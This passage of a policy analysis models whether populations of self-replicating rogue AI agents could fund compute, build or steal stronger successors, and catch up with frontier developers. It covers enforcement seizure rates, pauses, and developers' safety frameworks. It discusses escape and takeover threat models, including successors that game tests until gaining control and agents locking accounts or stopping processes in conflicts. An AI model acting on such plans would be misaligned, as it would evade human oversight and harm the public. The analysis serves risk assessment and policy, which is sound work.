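Tests of AI research show a similar split between checkable work and judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's latest measurements of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model three months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours, and one a year behind would have less than three.

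METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

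*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to what a population would need. Frontier agents had ten hours and one H100 to raise a small base model's score on a particular test, using any training method they liked. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. On one test of software tool use, though, an agent's model reached 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version.

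Each attempt would cost about $30 at current rental prices, so a population of agents could make thousands of attempts. It would also have to check for cheating, because some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already post-trained. Those agents were from early 2026, and today's best would probably do better.

Research inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

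*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures OpenAI published in November on its agents' performance. Without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference software. A population of agents could monitor a training run day and night, but weakness in inference software would make its reinforcement learning more expensive.

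The same agents look much less capable when their work has to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from benchmark trends that the best models on 1 September should succeed 80% of the time at tasks lasting 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps shrank to factors of 33 and 41. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks the companies' staff set may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

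The table compares the main examples by the help and computing the agents had.

| Work | Agents | Human direction | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training a small model | frontier models of early 2026 | people chose the target; none during the run | one H100 for 10 hours |
| Fermat proof, September | internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | one researcher | 6 billion output tokens |
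| Fermat proof, November | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 | statements and lemmas at the start, then no steering | 2 billion output tokens |
| Search for software flaws | Claude Mythos Preview | people chose the projects | 27 million output tokens |
| OpenAI's research | OpenAI's own agents | staff set priorities and judge results | up to $23,000 a day for one researcher |

None of these agents were weak when they did the work. OpenAI's top figure is $23,000 a day, enough to rent about 325 H100s. Nearly 1,500 copies earning $4 an hour would have to spend their entire surplus to pay for it.

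### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

If agents can easily produce ideas and code, progress may depend on how fast researchers can test them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about science in general. AI research has an advantage over fields such as drug research because its experiments need no laboratory or patients, but they do need chips, which a population of weak agents lacks.

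Suppose a population of agents spends $1 million a month on test runs of 10²² FLOP each. At $2.95 per H100-hour, a run costs about $20,500, so the population can afford about 49 runs a month. If one in five of the ideas it tests works, it finds about ten improvements a month. If weaker judgement lowers that rate to one in 50, it finds about one. More agents would produce more ideas, but the same budget would still limit the population to about 49 tests a month.

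There is another way to see the limit. If researchers spend a share w of their time waiting for experiments, and agents make everything else s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ [w + (1 − w) ÷ s].

If the work other than waiting goes 10 times as fast (s = 10), a developer that spends 20% of its time waiting works about 3.6 times as fast overall. A population with few chips that spends 80% of its time waiting works only about 22% faster.

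Evidence from the leading companies is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment.

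A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The October finding is stronger evidence on speed because it is based on a measured index of ability, though it could already be out of date.

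Anthropic's progress suggests a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check the conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version.

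Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), takes the doubling as evidence that a shortage of computing doesn't strictly limit what extra research labour can achieve, though he still thinks computing could become the bottleneck later. A population might face that bottleneck from the start. Anthropic's agents could run their experiments on some of the world's largest clusters, so their results are weak evidence about what agents with a few hundred chips could do.

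### The successor problem

If a population of weak agents trained or stole a stronger model, that model would help them only if it pursued their aims. The agents would have to make sure of this before giving it control of their money and machines. This is the *successor problem*, and developers face a version of it too.

Developers have not solved the problem of controlling more capable successors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reports that Anthropic expects AI systems may soon be able to design and train more capable successors on their own. Jack Clark told Axios that organisations still need to develop tools to "validate and verify" that what such systems do is correct and matches human intentions.

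Weak agents would be in a worse position than Anthropic because they would be judging a model more capable than themselves. That model might recognise their tests and behave well until it had control. The agents would also need to design good tests of its behaviour, and METR found that models are poor at this kind of work.

In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 outperformed the much weaker model that taught it, so weak agents might be able to train a stronger model that picks up what they are aiming at. But those tasks had known right answers, and the student had nothing to gain by misleading its teacher.

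The difficulty of controlling a stronger model depends on whether the agents steal it or train it themselves. A stolen model would keep the behaviour its developer trained into it, which might include refusing to take part in crimes or warning people about them. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, but the model still might not share the agents' aims. If the agents trained a model from scratch, they could make every training decision, but they would also have to do all the safety work.

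The problem also recurs with each new model. If each successor has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's aims, the original aims have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five successions.

### Why a population might go ahead anyway

Agents might trust a fine-tuned version of themselves more than an unfamiliar model. With an adapter, they could compare the two versions and return to the original if they disliked the result. But a small change in training can have wide effects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Fine-tuning is still the safest kind of succession, but it is the least useful here because it adds less ability than moving to a much stronger base model.

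Agents that see the danger might still take the risk. Let q be their chance of achieving their aims without a successor, q′ the chance with a loyal one, and a the chance that the successor is loyal. If a disloyal successor means certain failure, building one improves their odds when

a × q′ > q.

A population that expects defenders to shut it down might put q at 5% and q′ at 40%, in which case it should go ahead if the chance of loyalty is above 12.5%. If q were 30% and q′ were still 40%, the chance of loyalty would have to be above 75%. The successor problem would therefore restrain a desperate population less than one that was already doing well.

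Other populations might never consider the question. Weak agents that make mistakes in running a shop could easily overlook the risks of a new model and install it because it earns more. The risks would remain, but the agents would have one less reason to hold back. People could then face a strong model that neither they nor the agents controlled.

The agents may also have no settled aims that a successor could fail to share. In many agents, the goal is a few lines of text in the scaffolding, such as an instruction to earn money and start more copies, and that text can stay the same when the model changes. The Rogue Replication Timeline describes a similar scenario, in which most of the agents switch to a stolen model. When the goal is stored this way, the agents need a successor that follows instructions, which is much easier to get than one that has the right aims of its own. But a stronger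 model might refuse the instruction, or follow it in a way that the weaker one never would.

### Drift and conflict among copies

Agents' goals can also change without a new model. This is more likely to happen because agents edit their instructions or leave misleading notes for later copies than because of random copying errors. Software can copy a file exactly and check that the copy matches, so such errors need not build up as they do in living things. If 1% of copies change their goal at each generation and never change it back, about 18% of lines of descent will have changed goals after 20 generations, which takes two months if the population doubles every three days.

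Copies with different goals may fight over machines and money. Anthropic found that agents work together well when they treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble dealing with long-lived peers with their own goals. 冷眸 reports that in Anthropic's experiments on conflicting goals, more capable agents sometimes made matters worse by locking accounts or stopping processes before working out what caused the conflict. A population could reduce such fights by giving one agent authority over the rest, as in the second Fermat run, but investigators could then disrupt the whole project by finding that agent.

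## Whether the population could catch up with AI developers

Even if the population avoided such conflicts and could trust its successors, AI developers would keep improving their own models. Whether the population caught up would depend mostly on how fast its money grew compared with the cost of the model it wanted.

### A simple growth model

Suppose a population starts with $100,000 and doubles its money every two months. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $139 million, or 1,390 times the starting sum. The population could pay for it after about 10.4 doublings, or 21 months.

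The price may not stay at $139 million. If better methods cut the cost of the same level of ability sixfold each year, the population can afford it after 15 months. Matching the frontier instead would take 28 months if the cost of a frontier run triples each year, and the run would then cost about $1.9 billion.

| What the population wants | Money doubles every 2 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
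|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed level at a fixed price | 21 months | 63 months | 125 months |
| A fixed level that gets six times cheaper each year | 15 months | 27 months | 35 months |
| The frontier, at a cost that triples each year | 28 months | 25 years | never |

More generally, let M₀ be the population's starting money and C₀ the cost of its target today. The money grows at a rate g, seizures shrink it at a rate s, and the cost of the target grows at a rate f. The population catches up only if

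g − s > f

and it then needs a time of

t = ln(C₀ ÷ M₀) ÷ (g − s − f).

If the population's money doubles every two months, g is about 0.347 a month. If the cost of frontier AI triples each year, f is about 0.092. Without seizures, t is then 7.24 ÷ 0.255, or about 28 months. If the money doubles only once a year, g is 0.058, so the cost of frontier AI grows faster than the money. The population can catch up only if its money doubles in less than about 7.6 months.

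All these inputs are illustrative. No such population exists, so nobody has measured its doubling time, and $100,000 is just a round number. The yearly tripling matches an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, but Anthropic does not present it as a forecast. If growth were instead about 4.5 times a year, as Ho and colleagues' numbers imply, the 28 months would become 33.

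Errors in the starting cost have a fairly small effect on the 21-month estimate. At the late-November rent of $2.95 an hour, the 10²⁶ FLOP run costs $205 million, which adds about a month. If the population also spends four dollars on experiments for every dollar of final training, that adds about five months.

Errors in the growth rate matter far more. In the earlier example of copies renting H100s, with no shutdowns, a population whose copies each earn $4.40 an hour doubles every two months and reaches the frontier in 28 months. If each copy earns $3.46 an hour, the population doubles every twelve months and never reaches the frontier.

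### Seizures, limits on income and faster developers

If the authorities take 10% of the population's money every month, catching the moving frontier takes 48 months instead of 28. At 20% a month it takes 19 years, and above about 22.5% the population never catches up. A single raid that takes 90% of the money does less damage than steady losses of 10% a month, because the population can make up the loss in about nine months.

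The model also assumes that the population's money keeps doubling at the same pace from $100,000 to $1.9 billion, which is probably its least realistic feature. Copies compete with one another for work, and in the earlier example their combined surplus could never exceed about $92 million a year. If the population grows as before until it reaches that ceiling, it needs about 31 months to save $139 million. By then a frontier run costs $2.3 billion, and that cost is rising by over $200 million a month while the population saves less than $8 million a month. With its income capped, the population couldn't keep up with exponentially rising frontier costs. It could perhaps reach a fixed level of capability, unless it downloaded an equally good model first.

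Developers might speed up too, if AI takes over more of their research. In Anthropic's example, computing and the efficiency of methods each triple in a year, together equivalent to nine times as much computing. If progress were twice as fast, the increase would be 81-fold a year. If the population's own methods improved only threefold a year, its money would have to grow 27-fold a year just to keep pace. Even if its money doubled every two months, it would need more than eight years to catch up. This assumes that the developers' new methods stay secret. The gap would be smaller if those methods leaked or appeared in open-weight models.

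### The 2024 debate

Segerie, a co-author of *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) that safety researchers were paying too little attention to self-copying agents. He considered open-weight models a severe threat and wanted a nonproliferation treaty before it was too late. He expected the number of agents to level off at some point, but thought that if they learned to hide and resist shutdown, there was a 60% chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of human control.

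Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view in the discussion on the LessWrong forum. He argued that the agents would have to improve as fast as the leading companies with far less computing power, while people kept trying to find them and shut them down. A superintelligent system might manage this, but he thought the danger from agents near human level was overrated. He was more worried about the millions of models that people would deliberately put to work, including on sensitive tasks such as AI research.

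Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation had ever had. Ngo answered that more labour would make them easier to detect and shut down. He also thought that crime would be hard to prevent but that stopping the agents from paying for computing would be relatively easy. In the growth model, Ngo's argument means that s rises as the population gets richer. If s rises far enough, the population stops gaining on the frontier once it reaches a certain size, however fast it gained when it was small.

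Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher who co-wrote its 2023 report on ARA, defended a narrower claim, that roughly human-level agents could be very hard to eliminate even if the world made a concerted effort. His reasons were that many untracked chips were already scattered around the world, some countries might choose laxer rules, and governments had rarely eliminated insurgencies or hacker networks completely.

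But Wijk did not think the agents were likely to compete with developers who had many more chips. He expected that the world could shut them out of most of the chip supply and that their position would worsen as new chips came under tighter control. He said he was not predicting that they could get 5% of the world's chips. The world total is now a little over 50 million H100-equivalents, so 5% would be about 2.5 million, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

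Ngo and Wijk were mostly answering different questions, so both could be right. The evidence on chip smuggling and illegal cryptocurrency mining fits both Wijk's view that small operations are hard to wipe out and Ngo's view that large ones attract attention.

Another participant thought agents might have more computing power than the developers if they were good enough at hacking to steal most of what is on the internet. But most machines on the internet are of little use for AI. If two million hijacked TV boxes provide as much computing power as 40 H100s, matching what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would take about 87 billion boxes. Stolen data-centre chips would be far more useful, but their owners have a much stronger reason to watch for theft.

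Another objection, from economics, is that companies can also run agents that earn money and start more copies, while keeping the power to switch them off. If many companies do this, competition should lower the price of AI work or raise the price of chips until little profit remains. In the growth model, g would then fall towards zero even if no one detected or seized anything.

In 2026, a writer on the same forum forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the world's computing for AI inference. If half of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents run inference, 1% of those would be 250,000, more than eight times as many as a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. But the forecast is only an upper limit, and hijacked chips in many separate places would be hard to use for training.

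### What happens if developers slow down

Greenblatt accepted that the agents would probably struggle to keep up with developers who were improving as fast as they could. His main worry was that people might want to slow AI development if it began to look too dangerous. Developers could agree to stop, but uncontrolled agents would have no reason to and might then overtake them.

Whether the population could catch up has become a more practical question now that leading developers are discussing slowing down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, supports "pacing the frontier" through joint action by the leading companies and measures by governments. Anthropic says it would delay development if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards and it had not yet matched them. It won't promise to pause regardless of what others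 do, because it fears that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. That concern is about rival companies, but it would apply even more strongly to an uncontrolled population of AI agents, because nobody could negotiate with it.

In the growth model, a pause sets f to zero. If the pause lasts long enough, a population that doubles its money every two months catches the frontier in 21 months instead of 28. A six-month pause only shortens the 28 months to about 26. A long pause makes the biggest difference to a slow population. If its money doubles once a year, it never catches up without a pause, but does so in about ten years if the frontier stays still.

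The developers' lead in chips would do less to stop the population from catching up during a pause. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 226 times as much computing power as the 7,700 H100s that $200 million a year can rent. Normally, developers use part of that advantage to push the frontier forward. If they stop, the population only has to match one finished model rather than their total computing, and 7,700 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year. If the population's methods are a year behind and therefore need six times as much computing, the run takes about six years.

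A pause would also take away much of the help a population gets from developers, because the models and methods it could copy or steal would stop improving. The population would have to find better methods with its own agents and chips, and the sixfold yearly fall in the cost of a given ability would probably slow.

If only the leading closed developers paused, the makers of open-weight models might continue. At the current lag, they could catch up with the paused developers within months, and the population could download the released models, as could everyone else. The main weakness of the pause would then be the companies still training large models, and the population would benefit only because those companies had continued.

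A pause also needs enforcement, and Ngo argued that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also restrict the agents. He compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons while the United States and China raced to build something far worse than nuclear bombs. If the two countries were willing to stop their race, he expected them to be able to deal with the smaller problem too.

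Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that Ngo was right about this. He thought that cutting the agents off completely could be considerably harder than slowing the companies down, because companies have human employees and so are easier to track. A full defence might require measures that no organisation would accept, such as releasing controlled agents to commit crimes so that rogue ones could not profit from the same opportunities. He roughly estimated that powerful AI systems at large could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. If he meant a relative reduction, an attempt with a 50% chance of success would have a 40% chance instead.

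His point about employees is strongest for small populations. A population training a frontier model would need people too, because its 7,700 H100s would need a hands-on repair more than once a day. The chips would also draw about 11 MW. A government enforcing a pause would have to look for this kind of site to check that companies weren't cheating, and it would have legal powers that no inspector has today.

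In the growth model, while the cost of the frontier triples each year, the authorities have to take about 22.5% of the population's money every month to keep it from catching up. During a pause, they have to take about 29%, enough to stop the money from growing at all. This extra enforcement seems small beside the extra powers that governments would need for a pause in any case. But nobody knows whether they could take even 10% a month from agents whose money and machines were spread over many countries.

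Enforcement might still miss smaller sites. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take almost eight years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would threaten a short pause only if its agents found much better methods than the developers had, but it could finish during a ten-year pause. The rules would also have to distinguish between training new models and using existing ones. Defenders could keep using the best models to find and remove agents if the rules stopped only training, but a ban on using those models as well might leave defenders with tools no better than the population's.

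The slowdown case therefore looks weak if governments firmly enforce a short pause, but much stronger if the pause lasts many years, covers only the companies that agreed to it and leaves medium-sized clusters unmonitored.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

In the 2024 debate, Ngo said that ARA had started out mainly as a benchmark that was easier to measure than more serious dangers and tended to rise with them, but that people had come to treat it as a danger in itself. Greenblatt thought it was still a reasonable threshold, because a model that can't replicate probably can't do many worse things either. The largest developers have since moved closer to Ngo's position in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will respond as their models become more capable.

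According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt further tests and faster preparation, but would no longer trigger the stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the possible threats, and that it now believed replication at the levels it had first considered did not call for ASL-3.

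In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but none for replication. Anthropic counts research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts research as automated if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

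This version still covers the theft of weights, which is one of the population's routes to frontier-level AI. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND's SL4 once AI can automate research, but it does not promise to reach that level by itself.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously grouped replication with other abilities under "Model Autonomy". Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that group and kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category, meaning OpenAI tests for the ability and prepares safeguards before a model reaches a set level. The framework moved ARA to a list of research categories, and Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer delays a release.

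OpenAI tracks an ability only if there is a plausible and measurable path from it to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It considered the threat model for ARA "not yet sufficiently mature", but said the category could qualify later. It kept tracking self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI progress could be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse.

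Some critics objected that this was backwards, because the worst dangers from uncontrolled agents may be ones nobody has anticipated. That is a fair criticism of waiting for a detailed threat model. But the companies' choice makes sense for the narrower question of whether weak agents could reach the frontier, because copying is the easier part and research ability has much more influence on whether the copies could ever build something stronger.

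OpenAI's definition also understates the problem of replication. It counts only severe harm that agents could cause without using abilities from the tracked categories. If agents spread by breaking into well-defended computers, much of the danger falls under cybersecurity, which OpenAI tracks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began revising the framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

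OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes a related ability in its highest tier for loss of control. That tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and one example is acquiring resources and expanding "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement. By listing this ability among those of superhuman models, OpenAI gives little weight to the possibility that much weaker agents could do some of the same things.

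None of these policies can do much about a population that starts from another developer's open-weight model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release. All of these depend on the developer controlling the machines that run the model. They would not cover a population running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, even if OpenAI and Anthropic both restored replication as a threshold.
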